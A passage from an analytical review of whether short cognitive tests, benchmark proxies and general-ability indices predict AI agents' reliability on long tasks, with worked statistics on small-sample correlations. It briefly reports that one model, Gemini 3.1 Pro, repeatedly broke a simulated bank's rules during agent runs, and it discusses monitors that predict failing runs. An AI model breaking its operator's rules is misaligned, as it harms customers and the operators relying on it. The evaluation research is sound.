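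The five models ranked in the same order after 2 hours as after 12. Some agreement is expected, since the final score includes everything gained in the first two hours. But ranking the models only by the points they gained after hour two gives nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.9 with the two-hour scores). For models that learn from feedback, a short period of real work can therefore be a good guide to average progress.

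It is less clear whether the same would hold for reliability. A best-so-far score can't fall, so an agent that ruins its work in hour ten keeps its score from hour nine. The stockroom agent would have to continue from the damaged state. The curve is also smooth only when averaged over many tasks, while single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps.

Forecasts for single runs look much weaker. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that a failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how this figure can mislead. In its example, an agent solves one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run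 of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. But its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because it gives every run of the same task the same risk.

In comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Their signals were stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. Stopping bad runs early would have saved enough computation to be worthwhile only if the monitors had scored about 0.84 to 0.93.

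One reason is that agents change course. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents on long research tasks how confident they were at each step. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end, but no signal, including confidence, exceeded 0.60 halfway through. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, the agent changed search direction at least once in 87% of runs, so early confidence often concerned an approach that the agent later abandoned.

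Other results are more encouraging. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of interaction. *Divergent Paths* (2026) made predictions only when its classifier was confident. It stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on another, and its predictions for those runs were 84% and 90% accurate, respectively. Some of this success may come from recognising hard tasks, especially in the first round, when the agent has had little time to go wrong. Recognising hard tasks would help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which of several runs of the same task to stop.

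### When to run the real task instead

Whether a separate test is worth using depends on how well a small sample of the real work would predict models' success rates. Suppose the true success rates of the candidate models have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each model attempts ten randomly chosen tasks once. Near 50% success, chance alone gives each model's result a standard error of about 16 points. The sample results would then have a correlation of √(15² / (15² + 16²)), or about 0.68, with the true success rates. A separate test would need a higher correlation than that to be a better guide. With 100 tasks per model, it would need more than about 0.95.

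Ten tasks are much less useful for choosing among similar models. If the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation between their ten-task scores and their true success rates falls to about 0.30. However, a separate test validated on a wider range of models would also lose much of its correlation when applied to similar models.

Data from a working agent give similar errors. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), the success rate on 10 random tasks differed from the rate on the full set by about 12 percentage points on average. With 100 tasks, the error was about 3 points.

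Operators can also choose the sample more carefully. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail are little help in ranking them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across several kinds of new agent, the best selection methods gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 or more with those from the full benchmarks, although their predictions of scores were less dependable. Some agreement is inevitable because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark, and the method requires other agents to have already run all the tasks. For a broader choice of model, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the consistency of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

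All these methods reduce the number of tasks but keep each task at full length. For a job that lasts weeks, even ten complete trials may be impractical. But an operator who cuts each task short may miss failures that begin late, as in Serval's ledger, where most of the errors about repeated codes came in the second half.

A separate test could also be more useful for rare failures. If an agent wrongly deletes records in 1% of runs, an operator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A diagnostic that provokes the same weakness might expose it in a few dozen short trials, but only if the models that fail when provoked are also the ones that fail in ordinary runs.

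## How well do cognitive test scores correlate with agent performance so far?

The highest reported correlation between a short cognitive test and an agent benchmark is 0.95, found by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025) in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They proposed that success on long tasks depends on simpler capacities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and built small computer-generated tasks, called proxies, to measure them. The 0.95 correlation was between an adaptability proxy with roots in developmental psychology and SWE-bench, which measures the share of software issues an agent can fix. Three other proxies correlated with SWE-bench at above 0.8. A proxy of about ten steps also correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds of steps, though it is unclear from the abstract whether this was the adaptability proxy.

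A correlation of 0.95 would be very useful if it held for new models, because predicting agent performance that well can otherwise take about 100 real tasks per model. But its value as evidence depends on how many models the researchers tested and how many proxies they tried, and the abstract gives neither number.

### Few models and many proxies

To get an interval for a correlation r from n models, statisticians usually convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

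z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On Fisher's z scale, the 95% interval for a correlation is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Converted back to correlations, the interval around 0.95 runs from 0.42 to nearly 1 with five models, from 0.80 to 0.99 with ten, and from 0.88 to 0.98 with twenty. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so ten models may amount to only five or six independent cases.

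Testing many proxies also tends to inflate the best correlation, which the interval doesn't reflect. Suppose researchers test 20 proxies on eight models, and each proxy has a true correlation of 0.7 with the outcome. If the sampling errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show a correlation of about 0.94. With 30 models, it would still show about 0.84. In practice, the inflation would be smaller because every proxy runs on the same models, so the errors are partly shared. But the top proxy usually ranks first partly by luck, so its correlation should fall when someone tests it on new models.

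Luck alone probably doesn't explain Brown and colleagues' results. With five models and 20 independent proxies unrelated to SWE-bench, there is about a 12% chance that at least one proxy would reach a correlation of 0.95, and about a 2% chance that four or more would exceed 0.8. However, proxies that correlate with one another tend to have similar correlations with SWE-bench, so four high correlations are not four separate confirmations. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend testing more models on more proxies. Their model predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars. *PACE* (2026) takes a similar approach with selected questions from ordinary benchmarks.

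In small samples, there is also the problem that only large correlations are statistically significant. A correlation has to exceed 0.63 with ten models and 0.81 with six. If researchers mainly emphasise significant results, the correlations they emphasise will be large even when the true ones are moderate.

### NeuroCognition and its outside benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues compared the NeuroCognition tests with outside benchmarks on up to ten models. The intervals below follow from the formula above.

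| NeuroCognition score | Outside measure | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three tests | Average of 11 benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Raven's matrices, image | ARC-AGI 2 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Spatial Working Memory, hard, text | Long HotPotQA | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Card sorting, hard, text | LLM Task Interference | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

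The correlation of 0.86 is the most reliable of the four, but it mostly concerns general ability. Only two of the 11 benchmarks test agents, Terminal-Bench (which uses command-line tasks) and τ-bench. Most of the others are exams in knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

Haznitrama and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten of the 11 benchmarks. This method looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A single dimension, the general factor, accounted for 75% of the variation. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with this factor, and the loadings were 0.83 for Terminal-Bench and 0.82 for τ-bench. If only general ability connected NeuroCognition with τ-bench, their correlation would be about 0.86 × 0.82, or 0.70. The average NeuroCognition score may therefore be a fair guide to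 an agent's success rate, but this doesn't show that any of the three capacities matters in particular. *APTBench* (2025), however, found weak and mostly negative correlations between general and agent benchmarks.

The 0.87 for Raven's matrices depends heavily on one model. ARC-AGI 2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of them, and none of the other five models solved more than 10%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored highest on the image matrices, at 40%. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.65, and an interval based on the remaining five models includes zero. The 0.87 may also be inflated because it was picked out as the strongest of the NeuroCognition tests' correlations with ARC-AGI 2.

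The working-memory result should be the most relevant to agents, because Spatial Working Memory requires a model to track state over many turns. It was compared with Long HotPotQA, an adapted reading test. Each word of a question and its supporting passages arrives as a separate turn, the model's reply to each is fixed as "Okay", and the model answers at the end. The conversation is very long, but the model takes no actions and nothing it has read changes. The correlation between the two tests is 0.43, but it falls to −0.11 without GLM-4.5V, which had the lowest score on both. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.99 on Spatial Working Memory and 0.46 on Long HotPotQA, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 and 0.93.

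LLM Task Interference gives a model a question from one task after a conversation about another, such as an exam question after a series of film reviews. Its correlation with card sorting is low, even though both involve changing tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute this to LLM Task Interference involving one switch per item, while card sorting involves many. They may be right, but with ten models the result is compatible with a strong positive relation or a moderate negative one.

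### State tracking and tool use

*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with *CogBattery*, compares 18 models' scores on a state-tracking test with their published scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. Each state-tracking item gives the model a short list of changes to people's points. For example, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3, so he ends with 12. The main score covers 60 items with three, five or seven changes each. The model has to answer with a single number and may use at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room to write out its working.

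The study uses Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ between state tracking and the overall leaderboard score was 0.45, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.84. Without ties, this would mean that the two rankings put about 72% of model pairs in the same order. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Pearson or Spearman correlations for the same data, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures here. The ordinary correlation was 0.48. τ was 0.42 for the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks and 0.45 for its agent tasks, with equally wide intervals.

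A simpler test of one-step arithmetic did at least as well. Its scores had a τ of 0.72 with the overall score and 0.69 with the agent tasks. The difference between the two tests was not statistically significant, but the result doesn't support the idea that state tracking is what matters. State tracking also didn't reliably predict any of the leaderboard's 15 narrower categories better than arithmetic did. The arithmetic test can separate weak models from strong ones, but it can't rank the eight of the 18 models that answered all 90 questions correctly.

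The token limit also affected the state-tracking scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 items right because all its answers were cut off, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens and graded the last number in each answer, both models got all 60 right. Without Anthropic's three models, arithmetic no longer has an advantage over state tracking on the overall score. The state-tracking test may therefore partly measure whether a model gives a short answer when told to.

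The correlation with agent tasks rose to 0.72 when models were allowed to write out their steps and told to put the answer on the last line. But 12 of the 18 models then scored 60 out of 60, so most of the correlation must come from the gap between a few small models and the rest. Hou and colleagues conclude that their test is better suited to finding where answers deteriorate than to replacing tests of tool use.

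*Triangulating LLM Progress Through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè et al., 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.72 between 3-back accuracy and performance in dialogue games across nine open models. The games require models to interact over several turns, so they are closer to agent work than an exam is. But the interval around that correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.94, and it is one correlation among many, since the study covered 11 cognitive tasks or abilities. Momentè and colleagues call such links speculative.

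### Studies without an agent outcome

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, tested how well the confidence of eight models matched their accuracy. This could matter for agents, because an agent that is certain of a wrong answer has no reason to check it. In one of the five tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of 95 or 100 on all twelve factual questions, although the scorer marked four of its answers wrong. A system that called for human help whenever confidence fell below 80 would never have called for it. (The scorer was not perfect either. It marked one list of Nobel laureates wrong because the answer included a middle initial.)

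MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, was the only outside benchmark with published scores for all eight models. The average score on four of the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.64 with MMLU (interval −0.11 to 0.93). For the other four benchmarks, Oliveira had to estimate the scores of two to four models from their family and general capability, which tends to create agreement. Oliveira therefore claims no external validity for the overall score. Even a clear correlation with MMLU would have shown little about agents.

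*CogBattery* has a much larger sample of 54 models, but Hou and colleagues did not compare its scores with any agent outcome. They compared them with model size, and found that the main dimension underlying the 13 test scores correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Running the same models as agents would give far more precise results than the other studies have. If the models were independent, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.75. But most of these models are small, so the result might not apply to the models that operators use for long tasks.

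### Ratings of state, goals and recovery

Nearly all these outcomes are scores for correct answers or successful tasks. They can't show whether models that score low on a state-tracking test also lose track of state more often during tasks, because an agent can fail a task for many other reasons. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, come closer because they rated what agents did during their tasks. They analysed 1,451 trajectories, about 97 per model, in which 15 models served customers of a simulated bank.

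An automated process rated each trajectory on seven aspects of the agent's work, without access to the model's name or the final result. It gave a 1 if the agent fully met the requirement, 0.5 if it partly met it, and 0 if it failed. Three of the ratings cover whether the agent took in new information and used it correctly, whether its later decisions still served the customer's goal and respected the constraints, and whether it corrected its errors and kept to the correction. These are close to lost state, goal maintenance and recovery, respectively.

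The study also lists seven short-test scores for each model. Three of them are natural partners for these ratings. MRCR is a long-context test that works somewhat like an interference test. A long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. MultiChallenge tests whether a model can handle a conversation of several turns, including instructions that it received early on. The third score comes from asking a model how likely its own answers are to be correct. The published scores give these correlations:

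| Short test | Rating in agent runs | Correlation | 95% interval | With one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | Tracking state | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 0.61 (without MiniMax M3) |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping to the goal | 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.85 | 0.30 (without MiniMax M3) |
| Judging its own answers | Recovering from errors | 0.40 | −0.14 to 0.76 | 0.05 (without Claude Fable 5) |

The result for state tracking is the best evidence so far that a test resembling an interference test can predict lost state in an agent. The correlation remains fairly strong without MiniMax M3, whose MRCR score was 25 points below the next lowest. However, MRCR correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.73, with the rating for planning, so it may predict careful work in general rather than state tracking. The other two results each depend on a single model. Claude Fable 5 was the best at judging its own answers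 and the second best at recovery, and the remaining 14 models show almost no relation between these two abilities.

The measurements also have problems. Some short-test scores come from public sources that used different settings. No two people independently rated the same trajectories to check the automated ratings, and an AI assistant settled the 12 cases that the process did not accept automatically.

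Guo, Xu and colleagues tested prediction more strictly by leaving out all the models from one developer, fitting a formula to the rest, and using it to predict the results of the models they had left out. With all seven short-test scores, the formula predicted an agent's average rating with a typical error of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, modestly better than the 5.9-point error from guessing the average of the other models.

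The formula was also badly wrong about the model it ranked highest, which is where an operator would have relied on it most. It predicted a rating of 68.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of all 15 models, but the actual rating was 54.8, the second lowest. This does not seem to be bad luck, because when three models continued from the same saved points in earlier conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly broke the bank's rules more often than GLM-5.2 or Claude Fable 5. A general instruction to check the requirements before acting made little difference. Nothing in its short-test scores indicated this problem, as they were above the 15-model average on all seven tests.

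Each rating in this study covers a whole trajectory, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes throughout can get the same rating as one that works well at first and then deteriorates. No published study appears to correlate a score for interference, state tracking or goal maintenance with goal drift, or with an agent's decline over a long task. Wang and Sun compared interference scores with properties such as model size, as did *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, but neither compared them with how the models behaved as agents. Menon and colleagues came closest to testing a predictor of goal drift, but the models ranked differently in their experiment with two conflicting goals than in longer runs.

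## Do cognitive tests add anything to a measure of general ability?

Cognitive tests may correlate with agent performance simply because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Any test hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones would then correlate with success as an agent, whatever the test measures. A high correlation between an interference test and agent reliability would therefore not show that interference affects reliability, because a chemistry exam could produce a similar correlation.

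There is good support for this explanation. In the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, a single dimension accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, cite an earlier analysis that put the figure at around 80%, and they tested whether such a dimension can predict scores on another benchmark. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They calculated this component from five benchmarks and used it to predict the sixth with an S-shaped curve,

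score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

where z is a model's value on the component, and a and b come from fitting the curve to older models. On newer models the typical error was 6.8 percentage points. It was 8.0 points when they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, 10.2 with the amount of computation used in training, and 14.6 with the release date.

None of those six benchmarks tests agents. Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings for their agent forecasts because nearly all leading models have them, so the study doesn't show how well the component predicts agent success. No measure of the model alone could have fully predicted that success, because it also depends on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the study's simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

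### Removing general ability from a correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely a test and an outcome are related once a third measure, here general ability, is held constant:

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

where r₁ is the correlation between test and outcome, r₂ is the correlation between test and general ability, and r₃ is the correlation between outcome and general ability.

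Suppose a diagnostic correlates at 0.80 with agent reliability and at 0.86 with general ability, which itself correlates at 0.90 with reliability. The partial correlation is then (0.80 − 0.774) / 0.222, or about 0.12. General ability alone accounts for 81% of the variation in reliability, and adding the diagnostic raises this to 81.3%. If the relationships are linear, 0.12 is also the correlation an operator would find among models with exactly the same general ability, so it is the more relevant figure for choosing between models with the same index score.

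Partial correlations are sensitive to small errors. If the first correlation in the example were 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.34 instead of 0.12, and at 0.75 it would be −0.11. With 15 models, the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from −0.44 to 0.61, so a study of that size can't establish that the diagnostic adds anything or rule out that it adds a lot.

Any measure of general ability is also imperfect, which can make a diagnostic look useful when it adds nothing. Pimpale and colleagues found that Arena ratings and the main component shared 74% of their variation, a correlation of 0.86. If the two are equally good measures of general ability and their errors are unrelated, each correlates with it at about 0.93. If a diagnostic and agent reliability each correlated at 0.9 with general ability and had nothing else in common, controlling for either measure would still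 leave a partial correlation of 0.37 between them, all of it due to general ability that the measure had missed.

Controlling for a general index can also remove too much. If the index includes agent benchmarks, controlling for it removes part of the outcome that the diagnostic is supposed to predict. If resisting interference is one of the reasons strong models are strong, the control also removes a real cause. A partial correlation near zero would therefore mean that an operator who already has the index can skip the diagnostic, but interference could still play a part in agents' failures.

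### Forecasts from unrelated questions

Ordinary test questions can predict agent scores fairly well even when they have no obvious connection to the agent's tasks. *PACE* started with about 44,000 questions from 19 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming, planning, instruction following and image interpretation. It used them to predict the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks, all run in the same scaffold. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multimodal require fixes to real software, and SWE-bench Multimodal includes issues with screenshots or diagrams. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes a test that exposes a reported bug.

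For each agent benchmark, the method selects 100 questions from two lists. The first ranks questions by how closely models' scores on them match the models' ranking on the agent benchmark. The second is also based on how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the whole pool. Regressions then predict a model's agent score from its results on the selected questions. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 14 times, leaving out a different model each time and predicting its score.

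| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

This is a strong result for the price, since the 100 questions cost far less than 1% of what a full agent evaluation costs. The predictions may be less accurate for a new developer's model, because 11 of the 14 models had at least one other model from the same developer in the data used to predict them. The samples are also small. *PACE* gives no error bars, but a rank correlation of 0.67 among 14 models has an interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.39 without a step that allows for noise in the agent scores.

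With only 25 questions, the average error was 4.0 points and the average rank correlation was 0.83, about as good as with 100. One would expect this if most of the questions measured the same general ability. *PACE* compared its method with other ways of selecting questions and with running a random sample of the agent tasks, but not with a single general score, so it can't show whether the selection improves on such a score.

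The tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain only text, yet 63 of the 100 questions selected for it came from two benchmarks about images, one of visual puzzles and one of web pages. The same two benchmarks supplied only 16 questions for SWE-bench Multimodal, which does contain images. *PACE* suggests that the visual questions separated the models better because most models could already answer the programming questions. The method also accepts questions on which better agents consistently do worse.

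Some questions must also have been selected by chance. With 13 models to learn from, about one in 1,000 questions unrelated to the agent benchmark would still have a rank correlation with it above 0.8 or below −0.8. In a pool of 44,000, that is about 45 questions. Testing on a model that played no part in the selection keeps this kind of luck from inflating the accuracy figures, but luck can still distort conclusions about which abilities the agent benchmark requires.

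A diagnostic can therefore forecast agent scores well without sharing a mechanism with the agent tasks. *PACE* also warns that its forecasts may be less accurate for models unlike those it learned from, and that developers who knew the questions could train for them without building better agents.

### When general scores miss agent skill

*APTBench* found that general benchmark scores of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, did not predict the agent scores of their finished versions well. If general ability explains nearly everything, they should have predicted those scores well. The comparison covered up to 12 base models. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models with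 GSM8K scores above 92.

This is weaker evidence against the general-ability explanation than it looks. The models' MMLU scores differ by only two points, which leaves almost no room for a correlation to appear, and developers can add a lot of agent skill after the base model is finished. The scores also came from the developers' own reports. The result mainly shows that an exam all the models do well on is a poor measure of general ability.

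*APTBench* also wrote new questions from successful agent runs. In one kind, a model sees the first steps of a software repair and must choose the next plan or write the next command. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified, although fewer models had a public base version to test. Leaving out the questions with the longest contexts strengthened the correlation further. A short question taken from the work itself may therefore predict better than a long one, at least for software tasks.

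Some of the same researchers later ran base models directly as agents. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the base model continues a written record of a run whose first steps come from another model. They tested their own 30-billion-parameter model at nine points during its training. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27% during the stage when they added records resembling agent runs and introduced longer contexts. They made both changes together, so the study can't separate their effects.

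The agent test also still distinguished stages of training between which scores on the ordinary benchmarks changed only slightly. These were stages of a single model, so differences in size or design can't explain the result. Agent skill can apparently improve while general scores barely change, so a more specific test might add information. Qin and colleagues did not try a cognitive diagnostic at these stages, so we don't know whether one would have detected the improvement.

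### Profiles of ability

A profile of several abilities is an alternative to a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

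ADeLe starts with the questions instead of the models. A language model rates each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. One scale covers logical reasoning, several cover fields of knowledge, and another covers how unusual the question is. For example, in a well-known test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

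The researchers then measure how a model's success changes as each demand rises, which gives a level for each ability on the same scale as the demands. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low, even though it has more than enough of the other three.

For 15 models, a predictor that used these ratings forecast success on single questions better than predictors that used the text of the questions. Its advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. The models' profiles also differed in ways that a single score would hide. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while logical reasoning and social understanding were higher in models that reason at length before answering.

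These results don't show that a profile ranks models better than a general index does. Questions vary widely in difficulty, so a predictor can do well on individual questions just by identifying the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that the ratings on different scales are only moderately correlated, but those correlations describe the demands of questions, and models' abilities could still rise and fall together.

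ADeLe also doesn't test agents, and it has no scale for working memory, which Zhou and colleagues consider uninformative for AI systems. It does have a scale for volume, which they illustrate with an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. The exercise needs no more mathematical ability than one addition, but it gives a model ten chances to make a mistake. In that respect it resembles a long-horizon task more closely than most cognitive diagnostics do, although no addition depends on the result of another.

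### From benchmark scores to parts of a task

In their study of the simulated bank, Guo, Xu and colleagues also used the short-test scores to forecast each of the seven ratings separately, again leaving out one developer's models at a time. They measured predictive skill as

skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of guessing the average)

where the average comes from the models used for fitting. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than guessing the average has a skill of 0.

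| Rating in agent runs | Predictive skill | Rank correlation of forecast and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Planning | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Tracking state | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Keeping to the goal | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Monitoring progress | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Recovering from errors | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stopping at the right time | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The skill is positive for every rating, but the rank correlations are low, so the forecasts would have been little help in choosing a model. One weak model, MiniMax M3, explains much of the difference. Its forecast for the average of all the ratings was 54, while the other 14 forecasts were between 61 and 69. The overall skill falls from 0.37 to about 0.13 if MiniMax M3 is excluded from the score.

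Even that may be too favourable. The method uses a penalty to limit the weight of each short test, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength after trying several values on all the models. When they chose it using only the models available for fitting, the average error for the overall rating was 8.0 points, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average rating.

Scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, were negatively correlated with all seven ratings. The correlation with recovery from errors was −0.75, or −0.42 without Anthropic's models, two of which had the lowest IFBench scores and the best recovery. A correlation from 15 models may not hold elsewhere, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models are better at everything.

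### Does MRCR add anything?

The best candidate for a specific link is the correlation of 0.70 between MRCR, the long-context test with several similar requests, and the rating for state tracking. The published scores make it possible to control for other tests:

| Controlling for | Correlation of MRCR with state tracking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects | 0.57 | 0.06 to 0.85 |
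| Two very hard exams, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam | 0.51 | −0.03 to 0.82 |
| LongBench v2, a test of understanding long texts | 0.25 | −0.33 to 0.69 |

MRCR seems to add something to exam scores, and this is the most encouraging evidence for a diagnostic so far. But the evidence is fragile. After controlling for the two hard exams, the correlation is 0.51, and it falls to 0.32 without MiniMax M3. Exam scores are also imperfect measures of general ability, so controlling for them can leave a correlation of this size even if MRCR adds nothing beyond general ability.

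The last row is a more serious problem for an explanation based on interference. LongBench v2 doesn't mainly test choosing between similar requests, yet it correlated with state tracking at 0.74, slightly more than MRCR did. MRCR may therefore add to the exams by measuring a general ability to work with long texts. An operator might still want to measure that ability, but wouldn't need a test of interference to do so.

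MRCR is also reaching its ceiling. Five of the models scored above 92 out of 100, and their ratings ranged from 47 to 60 for choosing actions and from 38 to 69 for recovery. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.6 on MRCR but 47.4 for choosing actions, lower than the 51.4 for GLM-5.2, which scored only 72.3 on MRCR. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2 on MRCR and had the second-lowest recovery rating of all 15 models. The scales measure different things, so the lower ratings don't in themselves mean that models are worse at acting than at retrieving text. But models with nearly the same MRCR score differed widely in the quality of their work, and a test near its ceiling can't predict those differences.

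### Ratings that come from the same runs

Guo, Xu and colleagues also used the ratings to predict each model's overall performance on the bank tasks. The average error was 8.5 points when guessing the average, 6.9 with the short-test scores, 4.8 with the ratings, and 4.6 with both. But when the researchers chose the penalty using only the models available for fitting, the error was 4.8 with the ratings alone and 6.1 with both, so adding the short tests made the forecast worse.

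The comparison favors the ratings because they describe the same runs that produced the results. An agent that misses a required action gets a lower rating and is also more likely to fail the task. The comparison shows that the ratings capture something relevant to success, but an operator can't use them to forecast results early because the runs must be complete before anyone can rate them.

A better way to test whether benchmarks miss something is to check whether a model consistently does better or worse than its benchmark scores predict. Guo, Xu and colleagues divided the tasks into two separate groups and calculated the gap between each model's rating and its forecast in each group. For the overall rating, the gaps in the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.80. Some models therefore have consistent strengths or weaknesses as agents that these seven tests didn't predict, at least in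 this bank. Claude models tended to do better than predicted.

A more specific diagnostic might predict those gaps, but the correlation between models' gaps on the two groups of tasks was only 0.31 for state tracking (interval −0.27 to 0.58) and 0.01 for recovery. These ratings are among the closest to the capacities that cognitive tests are supposed to measure. If a model's gap changes that much between groups of tasks, even a perfect diagnostic would appear to predict it poorly.

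The researchers also tried to change the outcome directly by returning three models to saved points in earlier runs and editing one piece of content, either damaging something correct or repairing something wrong. They compared the result with an unedited run and one with only the wording changed. The edits did not change the average score in 12 of 17 groups of cases. Correcting a tool's name led to success once, but not when they repeated the run. Correcting a plan had no effect because the agent had already prepared its next action, which stayed the same.

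These experiments didn't confirm that the rated parts of the work cause success, but they were not a strong test of it. Agents were scored only at the end of the task, so an agent could benefit from a repair and then fail for another reason. The study also had only 38 cases, spread over damage, repair and several kinds of content.

### Level on an index, apart at work

Two models with similar general scores can differ considerably in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. But in Hong's November 2026 trial on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

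Such a gap could occur even if general ability were by far the best predictor. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.9 with success at this kind of work, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two models of equal ability would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and about 7% of such pairs would differ by 17 points or more.

A cognitive diagnostic might not predict such differences. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier trial on one employee's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first. The employee then found so many problems with its style and accuracy that they preferred to rewrite it from scratch. Poor style is not obviously related to interference or state tracking, and a factual error could come from either or from something else. To find out whether a diagnostic helps, someone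 would have to give it to models that score the same on a general index and compare its scores with the quality of their work.

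## Do short tests of best effort predict ordinary behaviour?

Employers face a similar problem with people. Two applicants with the same test scores can perform very differently at work, partly because a test shows what people can do when they try hard, while a job depends on what they do on an ordinary day. Psychologists call these maximal and typical performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces the distinction to Cronbach, whose example was an employee who has to be courteous in her daily work, not only when she is on her best behaviour.

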